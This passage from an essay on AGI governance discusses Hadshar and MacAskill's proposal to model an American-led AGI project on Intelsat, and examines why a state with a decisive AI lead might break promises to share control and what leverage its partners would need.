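In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought look for a model of such a commitment in Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States was far ahead of its partners in satellites when they founded Intelsat in 1964. Votes depended on investment, and the American share began at 61 per cent, but important decisions also needed some votes from other members. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973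 limited any member to 40 per cent. Hadshar and MacAskill propose a similar American-led project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

Intelsat shows that a country with a large technical lead can agree to share control and later accept a smaller share. But Washington's reasons for agreeing are less encouraging for AI. It wanted a Western system in place before Moscow could offer one, so the Soviet rivalry helped. It also needed foreign partners, because a satellite link requires a ground station at each end and the network was of little use without them. A powerful AI system, by contrast, could be extremely useful to the state that owns it even if nobody else took part.

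An early promise also has to hold when the leader would gain most by breaking it. This is Schweller's objection to institutional binding, and a decisive AI lead would be the most extreme case, because the gain from breaking a promise could be almost unlimited. A treaty that only required the winner to share later would have the same weakness as Baruch's offer to hand over the bombs later. Partners would be better protected if they held something the leader could not easily replace or seize, such as some of the computing power, located on their own territory, or a share in running the project from the start.

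America's partners have more to bargain with now than they would after the United States gained a decisive lead, but they would still find such terms hard to obtain. An American government that expects to win soon may prefer to wait, while one that fears losing to China may see shared control as a dangerous delay.
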